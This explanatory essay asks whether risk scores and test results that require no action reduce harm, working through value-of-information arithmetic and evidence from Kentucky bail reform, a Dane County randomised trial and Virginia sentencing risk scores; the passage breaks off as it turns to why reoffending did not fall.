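# Whether risk information that requires no action changes outcomes

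## How information about a risk can reduce harm, and when it cannot

Risk information is a score, rating, alert or test result that indicates how likely or severe a harm is. Judges receive scores for the chance that a defendant will skip court, hospitals run software that flags patients who may be getting worse, and city inspectors give restaurants hygiene grades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) test whether their models could help someone carry out a cyberattack. In many such settings, the person who receives the result may do nothing about it.

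There are decent reasons not to require action on risk information. A doctor or judge often knows things about a case that no formula includes, and almost every test raises some false alarms. But a warning that nobody acts on prevents very little, however accurate it is, and people can build an excellent test without deciding what anyone should do about a bad result.

### Four degrees of force

Words such as "algorithm" and "test" cover arrangements that bind people to very different extents. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes a spectrum from a human deciding with no algorithmic information to rules based on the algorithm dictating the outcome. Researchers tend to group together two settings between these extremes, one where the human sees only a prediction and one where the human also sees a recommendation. Predictions alone cannot determine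 a recommendation, because somebody has to decide at what level of risk the advice changes. Albright points out that the same predictions are compatible with many such choices.

Albright's recommendation setting still combines advice that the recipient can silently ignore with advice that takes effect unless the recipient objects. Separating the two gives four degrees of force. *When impact trials are not feasible*, a paper on prediction models for kidney disease, provides numbers for an example in which a patient has a 19% chance of kidney failure within two years and a possible policy would refer every patient above 2% to a kidney specialist.

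- *Information only*: the doctor sees the 19%, with no advice and no duty to respond.
- *Recommendation*: the screen adds that patients above 2% should see a specialist. The doctor may ignore this.
- *Default with override*: the referral goes out unless the doctor gives a reason against it.
- *Required action*: a hospital rule obliges the doctor to refer every patient above 2%.

The doctor's discretion, meaning the freedom to depart from what the risk information suggests, decreases from the top of this list to the bottom. Adherence, the share of cases in which doctors take the recommended action, does not necessarily rise as discretion falls. For example, doctors may follow an unenforced rule less often than they follow advice from a trusted colleague.

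Medical researchers classify their tools in a similar way. In *Systematic review of the effects of care provided*, Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017) reviewed 27 randomised trials of diagnostic prediction rules, which turn symptoms and test results into a probability of disease or a suggested action. They recorded whether each rule gave doctors only a probability or a course of action, and whether doctors could override the suggestion. Doctors could do so in most of the trials, but two Argentine trials of a score for bacterial pneumonia required them to follow its output.

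Adding a recommendation to a risk prediction can change behaviour even when the prediction stays the same. In Kentucky, where bail judges could already see defendants' risk levels, Albright estimates that adding a recommendation of lenient bail made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. The proposed explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation can share the blame with whoever wrote it if the decision goes wrong.

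### From a test result to less harm

Information about a risk can reduce harm only if it is new and accurate, it changes somebody's decision, and the changed decision reduces the harm. Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012), in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, describe the medical version as a "test-treatment pathway" that runs from the accuracy of a test, through its effect on what doctors do, to the effectiveness of the treatment. They wrote the paper because researchers kept measuring the effect on what doctors do and drawing conclusions about patient health outcomes.

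A prediction model is useful only if it adds to what its users already know. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that predicts which surgical patients will suffer nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. In the trial, anaesthetists who never saw the model's predictions also gave more preventive drugs to patients at higher risk. They may have learned from colleagues in the other group, or behaved differently because researchers were watching. It is just as likely that experienced anaesthetists already had a fair idea of which patients would get sick.

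A test's accuracy depends on both its sensitivity, which is the share of real hazards it detects, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe cases it wrongly flags. A test can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

Even an accurate and surprising result may not change decisions. Staub and colleagues cite a trial in which scans of patients with low back pain made doctors significantly more confident in their diagnoses but did not change their treatment plans. A trial of the Canadian CT Head Rule, a decision aid for ordering head scans in emergency departments, found no reduction in the rate of scanning. However, in an American registry, positron emission tomography (PET), which doctors use to look for cancer, changed plans about whether to treat in more than a third of patients. These were intended changes, which are weaker evidence than a record of what doctors did.

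Information can change a decision without improving it. Magnetic resonance imaging finds small breast tumours that conventional imaging misses, and surgeons often respond with more extensive operations. Staub and colleagues note that nobody is sure these operations improve patients' health. Women with false positive results undergo extra biopsies and sometimes lose a breast unnecessarily. There may also be nothing useful to do. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* gives the example of a test that is 99% accurate for a condition with no effective treatment.

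The one exception is that information can directly affect the person who receives it. Some studies found slightly better outcomes in back-pain patients after imaging, which the researchers attributed to reassurance, since treatment did not change. Bad or unclear results can also cause anxiety. These effects matter in medicine, but they seem unlikely to do much about a dangerous product or a polluted river.

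The "somebody" whose decision has to change is not always the person who ordered the test. Four kinds of people might act:

- The decision-maker is the obvious one: the judge who sets bail or the company that sells the product.
- An overseer, such as a regulator, a supervisor or a court, may see the same result and step in. The mere prospect can be enough. Albright quotes a school therapist on the difficulty of overruling a tool that rates someone as high risk: "and you're just going to let them go?"
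- The person at risk may respond directly. *The influence of medical testing on patients' health* notes that test results can lead patients to alter their behaviour and lifestyle, whatever the doctor decides.
- Members of the public may avoid a restaurant, switch to another product or put pressure on a polluter.

Risk information has to work through more steps when it relies on the public to act. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) examines laws that compel companies or agencies to disclose specific risks, such as the American requirement to post calories on menus. It finds that the effective laws complete an "action cycle". Consumers see the information, understand it and use it to choose, then companies notice the change in customers' choices and respond by lowering the risk. Any of these steps can fail, since consumers may have no alternative or may care more about price,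 and a company may find it cheaper to improve the published number than to reduce the risk. Hospitals that must disclose only some aspects of patient safety may let the undisclosed ones get worse, or discourage high-risk patients from coming. Weil and colleagues also describe managers who act before any customer has reacted, because they expect trouble once the figures come out.

### What a test is worth

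Decision theorists have a precise way of putting this. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding with a piece of information rather than without it. In terms of losses:

value of information = lowest expected loss without the test − average, over the possible results, of the lowest expected loss given each result

Stanford University's teaching slide *Value-of-Information* states that free information cannot make a decision-maker worse off, since they can always ignore it, and that information has no value to someone whose decision it will not change. Both statements concern a single person who decides freely and counts all the losses that matter. They may not apply when other people bear the harm.

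Suppose a company is about to release a product that has a 0.1 probability of being hazardous. If it is hazardous, releasing it will cause a harm of 40, in millions of dollars or any other unit. Holding the product back causes a loss of 5 whether or not it is hazardous. Without a test, releasing it has an expected loss of 0.1 × 40 = 4, which is less than 5, so releasing it is the better choice.

Now add a test that detects 80% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 10% of safe cases. A positive result comes up with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. Of that 0.17, real hazards make up 0.08, so a product that tests positive has a 47% chance of being hazardous. The expected harm from releasing it is almost 19, and the company should hold it back. After a negative result the chance of a hazard is about 2.4% and the expected harm is just under 1, so the company should release. The expected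 loss is now

0.17 × 5 + 0.02 × 40 = 0.85 + 0.80 = 1.65

where 0.02 is the probability of a hazard that the test misses. The test is worth 4 − 1.65 = 2.35. A perfect test would cut the loss to 0.5, the cost of holding back only the hazardous products, so this rather ordinary test already captures about two thirds of what any test could achieve.

The example so far assumed that the company counts the whole harm as its own loss. If it instead bears only a tenth of the harm, with the rest falling on customers and bystanders, but still bears the full loss from holding the product back, then after a positive result it expects to lose 1.9 by releasing and 5 by holding back, so it releases. It also releases after a negative result, so the test does not affect its decision. The total expected loss is again 4, and the test is worth nothing to anyone, including the customers. This happens even though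 the company reads the result correctly and makes no arithmetic error. A better test would not help, because even if the company knew for certain that the product was hazardous, its own share of the harm would be 4, which is still less than the 5 it would lose by holding back.

A rule requiring the company to hold back after a positive result reduces the expected loss to 1.65 and restores the whole gain of 2.35. The expected harm to outsiders falls from 3.6 to 0.72, while the company's own expected loss rises from 0.4 to 0.93. Such a company would probably prefer information that requires no action, and sincerely argue that the decision should be left to its judgement.

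The weaker degrees of force can also work here, but only if they change the company's costs enough. Releasing after a positive result saves the company about 3.1, so a default with override will hold only if overriding it costs at least that much in delay, embarrassment or legal exposure. Having to type a sentence into a form probably costs less than that. A recommendation might work by increasing the company's blame for any harm. If ignoring official advice raised the share of the harm that the company had to pay for from 10% to above 27%, holding back would be cheaper than releasing.

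So far the rule looks like an easy win, and that depends heavily on the quality of the test. Raise the false-alarm rate from 10% to 70% and leave everything else alone. A positive result now comes up with probability 0.08 + 0.63 = 0.71, and the rule produces a loss of

0.71 × 5 + 0.02 × 40 = 3.55 + 0.80 = 4.35

which is worse than having no test. For every 8 hazardous products that it stops, the rule also stops 63 safe ones. A company that bore the whole harm and was free to choose would see that a positive result from this test means little, release anyway, and keep the loss at 4. The rule stops paying for itself once false alarms pass about 62%.

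| Who decides, and how | Expected loss, 10% false alarms | Expected loss, 70% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tests; the company releases | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Free to choose, bears the whole harm | 1.65 | 4.00 |
| Free to choose, bears a tenth of the harm | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Must hold back after a positive result | 1.65 | 4.35 |

The example leaves out that decision-makers sometimes know something about a case that the test does not detect. A required action prevents them from using that knowledge. The resulting loss varies from place to place and can be smaller than professionals think. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones.

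Real institutions also rarely know the probabilities and costs precisely, but they can still do this sort of calculation with rough figures. Kappen and colleagues recommend it as an inexpensive first step for any medical prediction model, because a model that cannot plausibly improve decisions is not worth an expensive trial. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly ties the practical value of testing AI for dangerous capabilities to whether the findings inform decisions about deployment.

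### How researchers find out whether information helped

Suppose a hospital starts showing doctors a risk score, and fewer patients die the following year. The score may have helped, but the hospital may also have hired more nurses. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two effects, so researchers look for a better estimate of what would have happened without the score.

The most trustworthy way to test whether risk information changes outcomes is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the information, so the groups differ only by luck and the information itself. For risk scores, researchers often randomise doctors or hospitals rather than individual patients (a cluster-randomised trial), because a doctor who sees scores for half of her patients may learn to guess them for the other half. The drawback is that a few unusual doctors can skew the comparison. Randomisation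 matters in practice. *Accuracy and clinical effectiveness of risk prediction tools for pressure injury occurrence*, a review of reviews on tools that predict bedsores, found that the only studies suggesting a benefit to patients were non-randomised ones with a likely high risk of bias.

Courts and governments seldom randomise, so much of the evidence on them comes from two other designs. One is *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a group that received the information with the change in a group that did not. Suppose harm falls from 12 to 9 cases per hundred in a county that introduces a risk score, and from 12 to 11 in a neighbouring county that does not. The estimated effect of the score is a fall of 2 cases per hundred. This estimate is right only if harm in the first county would also have fallen by 1 without the score.

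*Regression discontinuity* uses a cut-off. If a recommendation applies only to people who score 50 or more, a sudden jump in outcomes between scores of 49 and 50 is probably due to the recommendation, because people with those scores are nearly alike. This works only if nothing else changes at 50, and it estimates the effect only for people who score close to 50.

Each of these designs yields an estimate with a margin of error, which researchers usually report as a 95% confidence interval. The method used to calculate this range would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. When the interval includes "no effect", the study has a null result, which may mean that there is no effect or that the study had too little data to detect one. Sanders and colleagues pooled five trials of prediction rules for appendicitis and found that the groups that used a rule had 32% fewer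 operations that turned out to be of no benefit (risk ratio 0.68, confidence interval 0.43 to 1.08). Their summary describes this as no effect, but the data are compatible with anything from a 57% reduction to an 8% increase.

When a study finds that information alone had no effect, the reason is sometimes that the information was sound but people were free to ignore it. Requiring action fixes only one of the three links, by ensuring that the result changes the decision. If the test was inaccurate or the action didn't work, a requirement would have made people do more of something useless, as with the product test that gives 70% false alarms. Doctors who disregard a warning may also be doing so for the very patients who would benefit least from acting on it.

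In a trial on preventing nausea, Kappen and colleagues randomised 79 physicians, who treated more than 12,000 patients. One group saw each patient's predicted risk on a screen throughout the operation, without advice on what to give. These physicians gave more preventive drugs than the other group, but their patients had just as much nausea. The model may have predicted too poorly, the physicians may have increased the drugs by too little, or the drugs may have worked less well than believed. The trial data could not distinguish between these explanations. In interviews and a survey, physicians reported that deciding what to prescribe from a probability alone took real effort in a busy operating theatre.

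The researchers then reintroduced the model in the same department with a treatment recommendation attached. Prescribing changed much more this time and nausea became less common, which suggests that the number alone had not changed physicians' prescribing enough. But the second study was a before-and-after comparison, and 34 of its 42 physicians had been in the first trial and had heard its results, which may have prompted some of the extra prescribing. Physicians could also decline the recommendation, and neither study measured whether requiring them to follow it would have spared more patients nausea or only given more patients drugs they did not need.

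## Bail decisions in Kentucky and Wisconsin

Kentucky gave its judges a score first and advice later, much as happened with the anaesthetists, but across the whole state and over several decades. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides on what terms the defendant can go home before trial. The judge can accept a promise to return to court or set money bail, which the defendant must post to leave jail. A released defendant may miss court or commit a crime, and a defendant who can't pay stays in jail without a conviction. In 2020, the news site The Intercept reported on a Kentucky man with a moderate risk rating who could not afford $15,000 bail and pleaded guilty after six months in jail.

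Supporters of risk scores hope that judges can jail fewer people without increasing crime if they know which defendants are risky. Albright cites a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which letting an algorithm make the decisions could cut jail populations by 42% with no change in crime. In Kentucky, judges still made the decisions, and the gains were much smaller.

### From an optional score to a default

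Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. The first tool had six questions. In 2006 the state's pretrial agency replaced it with its own checklist, which had twelve yes-or-no questions by the spring of 2011, mostly about the defendant's criminal record. A pending case added 7 points and a previous felony conviction added 1. Scores could range from 0 to 24, with scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high.

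Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court employee phoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and could pass on the risk level, but not the points it was based on. The judge then decided in a few minutes. Until 2011, judges had no duty to consider the risk level, and many disregarded it.

The number of people incarcerated in Kentucky grew a lot between 2000 and 2010. The legislature responded with House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011. It required judges to consider the risk level and told them to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Albright calls this a recommendation, but among the four degrees of force it counts as a default with override, because a judge who wanted to set money bail had to give a reason. Saying "flight risk" to the court employee on the phone was enough, and The Intercept reports that nobody oversees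 how judges use the scores or penalises judges who ignore them.

Before the law, only 32% of defendants were released without money bail. Under it, about 90% qualified because they scored below 14 on the risk scale. Albright calculates that a cut-off of about 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing. Legislators chose 14 because they wanted judges to be more lenient, not because of anything in the scale itself.

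In July 2013 Kentucky switched to the Public Safety Assessment, a new tool developed by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a charitable investment firm. It uses nine factors from court records and needs no interview with the defendant. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and has a separate flag for violence.

### What happened to releases and crime

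In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson used data on more than a million Kentucky criminal cases to study the effects of the 2011 law. She looked for a break in the monthly figures when the law took effect.

Bail-setting changed at once, and the share of defendants released without having to post money rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. But the share who got out of jail before trial by any route rose only slightly, presumably because many defendants who no longer had to pay would have paid and gone home anyway. For example, if two thirds of those 13 extra defendants per hundred would have paid, the law got only about 4 more people per hundred out of jail.

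Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose slightly, roughly as one would expect if judges had simply become more lenient. Judges who had become better at telling risky defendants from safe ones could have detained some of the riskier defendants who used to go free, and so released a few more people overall without increasing crime.

The change in bail-setting did not last either. By the beginning of 2016 more than half of the initial effect had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Judges may have paid attention to the law while it was new and then slipped back into habit, since they could override it with a couple of words. Some may have become more cautious after releasing a defendant who went on to commit a crime. The case records do not show which of these happened, but a study of only the first few months would have overstated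 the long-run effect by a factor of two or more.

The Arnold Foundation, in *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014), gave a much more favorable account of the tool that replaced Kentucky's own in 2013. It said the state's courts had cut crime by defendants on pretrial release by "close to 15%" while raising the share of defendants released from 68% to 70%. The share of released defendants whom police arrested again fell from 10% to 8.5%.

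This was a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Some cases from the six months were still open, so more arrests could follow, and a footnote gives the eventual reduction as between 10% and 15%. The comparison period was the four years before July 2013. Almost exactly halfway through it, House Bill 463 took effect, which required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Because half of the comparison period came before this rule, the fall in arrests could partly reflect a change in how police handled the same behaviour.

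The Arnold Foundation also reported that defendants with the violence flag were 17 times as likely as others to be arrested for a violent offence while on release (8.6% against 0.5%). This is evidence that the flag predicts violence, but it is little evidence about whether the flag prevents violence, because only a select group of judges saw it during those six months. The Intercept reports that the switch to the new tool did not change how many people Kentucky released, so a better formula on its own seems to have had very little effect on judges' decisions.

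### The same score with a recommendation added

The 2011 law made many changes, so Stevenson's estimates measure their combined effect. Albright set out to isolate the effect of one change, the recommendation. The law added a recommendation to release defendants who scored below 14, but it did not change how court employees calculated the risk level. Defendants who scored 14 or above had the same label as before and no recommendation for or against release.

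Albright used about 131,000 initial bail decisions made by district judges between 18 March 2011 and 30 June 2013, though the regression tables list about 142,000. The period runs from the day Kentucky last adjusted its checklist to the day before the Arnold Foundation's tool replaced it. The sample excludes offences for which the law required police to stop making arrests, because including them would have changed the mix of defendants partway through the study.

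The first of two designs is a difference-in-differences, with high-risk defendants as the comparison group. Before the law, 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants got lenient bail, meaning release without a money condition. The recommendation raised this share by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half. The increase ranged from 10 to 20 points across individual scores and was proportionally larger for riskier defendants. It was 14.8 points from a base of 60% at a score of 0, and 10.1 points from a base of 18% at a score of 13.

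The two groups followed parallel trends before June 2011, as this design requires, but Albright has less than three months of data from before that date, which is rather weak evidence.

The second design focuses on the cut-off. After the law took effect, defendants who scored just below 14 were 13.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those who scored just above. A simple regression discontinuity can't attribute all of this gap to the recommendation, because the label also switches from moderate to high at 14, and the share of defendants with a previous felony conviction jumps from around 40% to 60%.

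Both differences existed before the law, when there was no recommendation. Albright therefore measured the jump at the same cut-off in the earlier period and subtracted that jump, which was 6.1 points. The remaining 7.6 points are the estimated effect of the recommendation, on top of a rate of 16% for defendants who scored 14. This method is called differences-in-discontinuities.

The law also required judges to look at the risk level, which some had been ignoring. If the risk level affected more decisions after the law than before it, then subtracting the earlier jump removes too little, and some of the 7.6 points come from judges considering the risk level for the first time. Albright checked for this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation does not.

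| Boundary | Jump in lenient bail before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (label and recommendation change) | 6.1 points | 13.7 points | 7.6 points |
| Low to moderate (only the label changes) | 6.7 points | 8.3 points | 1.6 points |

The label's effect was nearly as large before the law (6.7 points) as after it (8.3 points). The ratio of the two implies that judges were already using risk levels in about 81% of cases before the law. Dividing the 6.1-point jump at the main cut-off before the law by 0.81 to adjust for this gives 7.5 points for the label, which leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.

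The 81% figure is an estimate from under three months of data, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that many judges disregarded the tool. But the result would hold even if the figure were off by a fair amount, since by the same arithmetic the recommendation's effect would vanish only if judges had been using the risk level in fewer than about 45% of cases. However, the estimated increase in lenient bail for marginal cases has fallen as Albright revised the paper, from 50% in the March 2024 version to 40% in November 2024 and 30–40% in April 2025.

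Another check uses defendants with a misdemeanour charge and a score of 0. They had no criminal history, and a judge could tell within seconds that they were low risk, so the label added no new information. The share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Reputational cover

Albright argues that judges respond to a recommendation based on a risk level they could already see because the recommendation changes the consequences they face for a mistake. Kentucky's judges are elected, and if they release someone who then commits a violent crime, everybody can see the error. If a judge sets bail that a harmless defendant cannot pay, nobody will find out that the defendant would have behaved well if released. If a defendant posts money bail and then commits a crime, the judge appears to have been right to be strict.

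In the model, the judge sets money bail when

chance of misconduct × cost to the judge of misconduct after lenient bail > chance of detention × cost to the judge of detention

Suppose money bail leads to detention half the time, and each detention brings the judge 1 unit of criticism. Setting money bail then brings an expected 0.5 units. The defendant has a 15% chance of misconduct, which would bring the judge 4 units, so leniency brings an expected 0.6 units and the judge sets money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release, and the judge can tell an angry public that lawmakers made that choice. If this lowers the criticism for misconduct from 4 units to 3, leniency brings an expected 0.45 units and the judge releases the defendant. The defendant's risk hasn't changed, but the highest chance of misconduct the judge will tolerate has risen from 12.5% to 16.7%.

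Judges already had the risk level, so the increase in lenient bail after a recommendation was added is evidence that recommendations do more than convey information about risk. It does not prove that blame was the reason. Some judges may have thought they ought to do what the legislature asked. The default also meant that judges did not have to explain a lenient decision, which is convenient on a short phone call.

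Judges can also learn about risk from a recommendation. The word "moderate" has no number attached, so a judge who learns that the state wants moderate-risk defendants released may conclude that moderate risk is lower than it sounds. This explanation does not easily account for the results among misdemeanour defendants who scored 0, since no judge needed reassurance about them.

Evidence from elsewhere gives the blame theory some support. Albright mentions reports that New York City judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail killed six people, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

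Elections offer a more systematic test. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that bail judges up for re-election in competitive partisan elections were much more likely just before the vote to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. If the judges had followed the recommendations because they found them more informative, they would have had no reason to stop after the election.

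Judges can also use risk scores as cover for a harsher purpose than Kentucky's legislature intended. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, reports that they invoked the scores selectively to justify punitive decisions that helped them cope with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A judge who cites a score only when it supports a decision already made gains cover without letting the score affect the decision.

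### How the two Kentucky studies fit together

Stevenson's and Albright's findings are compatible, although Stevenson's study is often cited as evidence that risk assessment achieves little and Albright's as evidence that recommendations are powerful. The studies measured different things over different periods. Albright measured the judge's first bail decision. On that outcome the two studies found similar increases, 13 percentage points in one and about 15 in the other. Stevenson also tracked later outcomes and found that most of the change in bail had little effect on who was in jail. Albright's data end in June 2013, so the result is an average over the first two years and excludes the later period, when the effect wore off.

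The two studies may have different baseline levels of leniency. Albright's baseline of 31% comes from less than three months of data, counts only first decisions by district judges and leaves out the offences that moved to citations. Comparing the studies in percentage points is therefore safer than comparing them in relative terms, because a small difference in the baseline makes a large difference to the relative change.

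Adherence was low even when the effect was strongest. Adding 15 points to 31% gives 46%, so judges still set money bail or ordered detention for about half of the defendants whom the law directed them to release. If some judges responded because the law gave them reputational cover, that may also help explain why the effect faded, though neither study tests this. A judge can defend a release by pointing to a new law that voters have read about, but this probably works less well five years later, when they have forgotten it.

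### Unequal effects by race

The recommendation was the same for everyone with the same score, but its effect differed by race. In the March 2024 version of the paper, Albright estimates that it raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores got lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to get it.

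Differences in scores account for only part of the overall racial gap. Black defendants in Kentucky had higher scores on average, mainly because more of them had missed court before or had previous felony or violent convictions. If judges had followed the recommendation in every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. Because judges used discretion, the actual gap was 9.3 points, almost three times as large.

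Individual judges may have followed the advice for white defendants and overridden it for Black ones. Earlier research described by The Intercept found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override moderate scores and set money bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson interpreted this to mean that judges took "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones.

In Albright's data, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect seems to come mostly from differences between judges. When the analysis allows judges to differ in how much they responded to the law, the racial difference shrinks from 8.0 points to 1.7 and is no longer statistically significant. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for all defendants, by about 4 points for every additional 10 percentage points of Black defendants in their caseload.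 Stevenson likewise found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for regional trends.

It is unclear why those judges responded less. Albright suggests that they expected a recommendation to protect them less in racially mixed places, where lenient reforms may attract more public scrutiny. But in more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, and the relationship between a county's racial makeup and its judges' response loses statistical significance once the analysis accounts for whether the county is rural. Whatever the reason, the statewide policy delivered most of its benefit in counties where few Black defendants live.

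### A randomised trial in Dane County

Both Kentucky studies depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the law. Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the tool Kentucky adopted in 2013. Starting in 2017, each case was randomly assigned to have the judge receive the assessment or not. The assessment included the two scores, the violence flag and a recommendation on bail. Judges mainly chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a promise to return with no money up front. Because the trial compared the whole package with no assessment, it cannot, unlike Albright's study, separate the effect of the scores from that of the recommendation.

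*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. Giving the judge the assessment had little overall effect on bail decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. It may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as risky, while racial differences hardly changed. The researchers described the data as preliminary and the differences between men and women as no more than suggestive.

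The assessment could have improved the judge's decisions without changing them on average. If it led the judge to release ten harmless defendants who would otherwise have faced cash bail, and to set cash bail for ten risky ones who would otherwise have gone free, the overall rate of cash bail would stay the same. The trial's latest publication, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), therefore examines whether the judge made fewer mistakes.

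Mistakes in bail decisions are hard to identify because only one of the two kinds is visible. We can see when someone given a signature bond misses court or commits a crime. We can't see when someone given cash bail would have done neither without it, because nobody knows what that defendant would have done under a signature bond.

Randomisation lets researchers compare how often two groups faced cash bail needlessly, even though they cannot observe which defendants did. Because defendants are assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain the same share who would have behaved under a signature bond. Suppose this share is 80%, and that 60% of all defendants in one group and 65% in the other received a signature bond and behaved. Then 20% of the first group and 15% of the second must have faced cash bail needlessly. The difference is 5 points, and it would be the same if the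 true share were 70% or 90%.

On this measure, the assessment did not make the judge's cash-bail decisions more accurate. One possible reason is that the judge learned little from it, since it relies on criminal history and the current charge, which judges mostly know already. Another is that the same judge handled cases from both groups and may have learned to guess the missing scores. With fewer than 2,000 cases, the trial may also have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

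The researchers then asked how the recommendations would have performed if they had decided every case without a judge. They could only estimate a range, since the trial never ran such a system, but the recommendations alone generally did worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw the assessment. Angelova and colleagues found the opposite for most of the judges they studied, whose overrides of an algorithm made outcomes worse. The two studies used different tools, courts and definitions of a mistake. The Dane County result also depends on how the county translated scores into bail recommendations, and someone who cared much more about preventing crime than about avoiding needless cash bail might rank the options differently. Requiring the judge to follow the recommendations as they stood would probably have led to more mistakes.

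## Felony sentencing in Virginia

A bail judge mainly has to predict what a defendant will do before trial. A sentencing judge also has to decide how much punishment a convicted person deserves, which no risk score measures. Virginia began giving judges risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. The judges used them but often gave priority to other considerations.

### A tick box on the cover sheet

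In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required offenders to serve at least 85% of their sentences and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, the legislature also set a goal of diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. A new Sentencing Commission designed a risk score to identify the safest ones, tested it in six court circuits and launched it statewide in July 2002.

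The score covers people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud if they have no violent convictions and the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. It predicts whether they will be convicted of a new felony within three years of release. The original version used age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. If an offender scores below the cut-off, the probation officer or prosecutor who fills in the worksheets ticks the box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. The alternative can be probation or, for someone facing prison, a shorter stay in a local jail.

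Virginia's judges must give a written reason for a sentence outside the guidelines. For an offender with a tick, both the usual sentence and the alternative count as within the guidelines, so a judge can ignore the tick without explaining why. The tick is therefore a recommendation, and a weaker measure than Kentucky's default. But it also makes leniency easier, because a judge no longer has to justify diverting the offender.

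A separate score for sex offenders, introduced in July 2001, could only make the guidelines harsher. For offenders who scored above one of three cut-offs, it raised the upper end of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%.

### Different people in prison, but no fewer of them

The tick affected sentences. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a working paper by Stevenson and Doleac (2019), compared nonviolent offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it. Offenders who barely qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. *Online Appendix*, the supplement to the later journal version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023), put the difference in sentence length at about 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months. Still, judges diverted only 44% of the offenders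 with a recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in the journal version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders who were eligible for the score with those who were not, before and after July 2002. In the appendix results, which cover about 65,000 cases, the share of eligible offenders who went to jail or prison rose by 1 percentage point (confidence interval −0.7 to 2.7), and the share with a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 points (−0.3 to 1.9). Neither change was statistically significant. The working paper had reported a small but statistically significant increase in reoffending, which did not hold up in this later analysis. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that the score brought no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

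The 6-point gap at the cut-off and the zero overall effect can both be true. Suppose 60% of offenders on each side of the cut-off used to go to jail or prison. If the share drops to 57% among those with a tick and rises to 63% among those without, the gap is 6 points and the total stays the same. Something like this seems to have happened in Virginia, where judges treated a missing tick as a reason to be stricter, although the legislature meant the score only to reduce sentences. A comparison at the cut-off cannot detect this, because it measures only the difference between the two sides.

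Offenders just above the first cut-off on the sex-offender score got sentences about 34% longer than those just below it. But among people convicted of rape, average sentences fell by about 24% after the score was introduced, and the share who went to jail or prison fell by 5 percentage points, which the score's designers did not intend. Judges may have used low scores to protect their reputations when they were lenient, as Albright suggests Kentucky's judges did with a recommendation. But Stevenson and Doleac (2023) report in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* that sentences for sexual assault rose sharply. The state had also raised the lower end of the recommended range for that offence, so leniency became riskier for judges.

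As in Kentucky, the effect faded. The gap in sentences at the nonviolent cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share of recommended offenders whom judges diverted fell gradually from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) reports a slightly higher share, 42%, for 2016. The novelty may have worn off, as it perhaps did in Kentucky, or judges may have tried the score and learned little from it.

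### Why reoffending did not fall

If judges imprison riskier offenders instead of safer ones, crime should fall even if the number of prisoners stays the same. Stevenson and Doleac could not detect a fall, and they tested three explanations for this.

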